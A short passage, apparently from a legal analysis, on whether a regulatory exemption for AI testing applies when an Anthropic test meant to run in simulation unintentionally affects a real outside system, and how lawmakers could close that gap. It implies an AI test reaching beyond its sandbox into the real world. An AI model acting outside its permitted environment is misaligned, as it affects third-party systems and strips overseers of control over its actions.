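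The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission another possible argument. But Anthropic intended its tests to run in a simulation, so a court might have to decide whether a test counts as real-world testing when its designers did not know it had reached the real world. Lawmakers could settle the question by ending the exemption whenever a test affects an outside system, even unintentionally.
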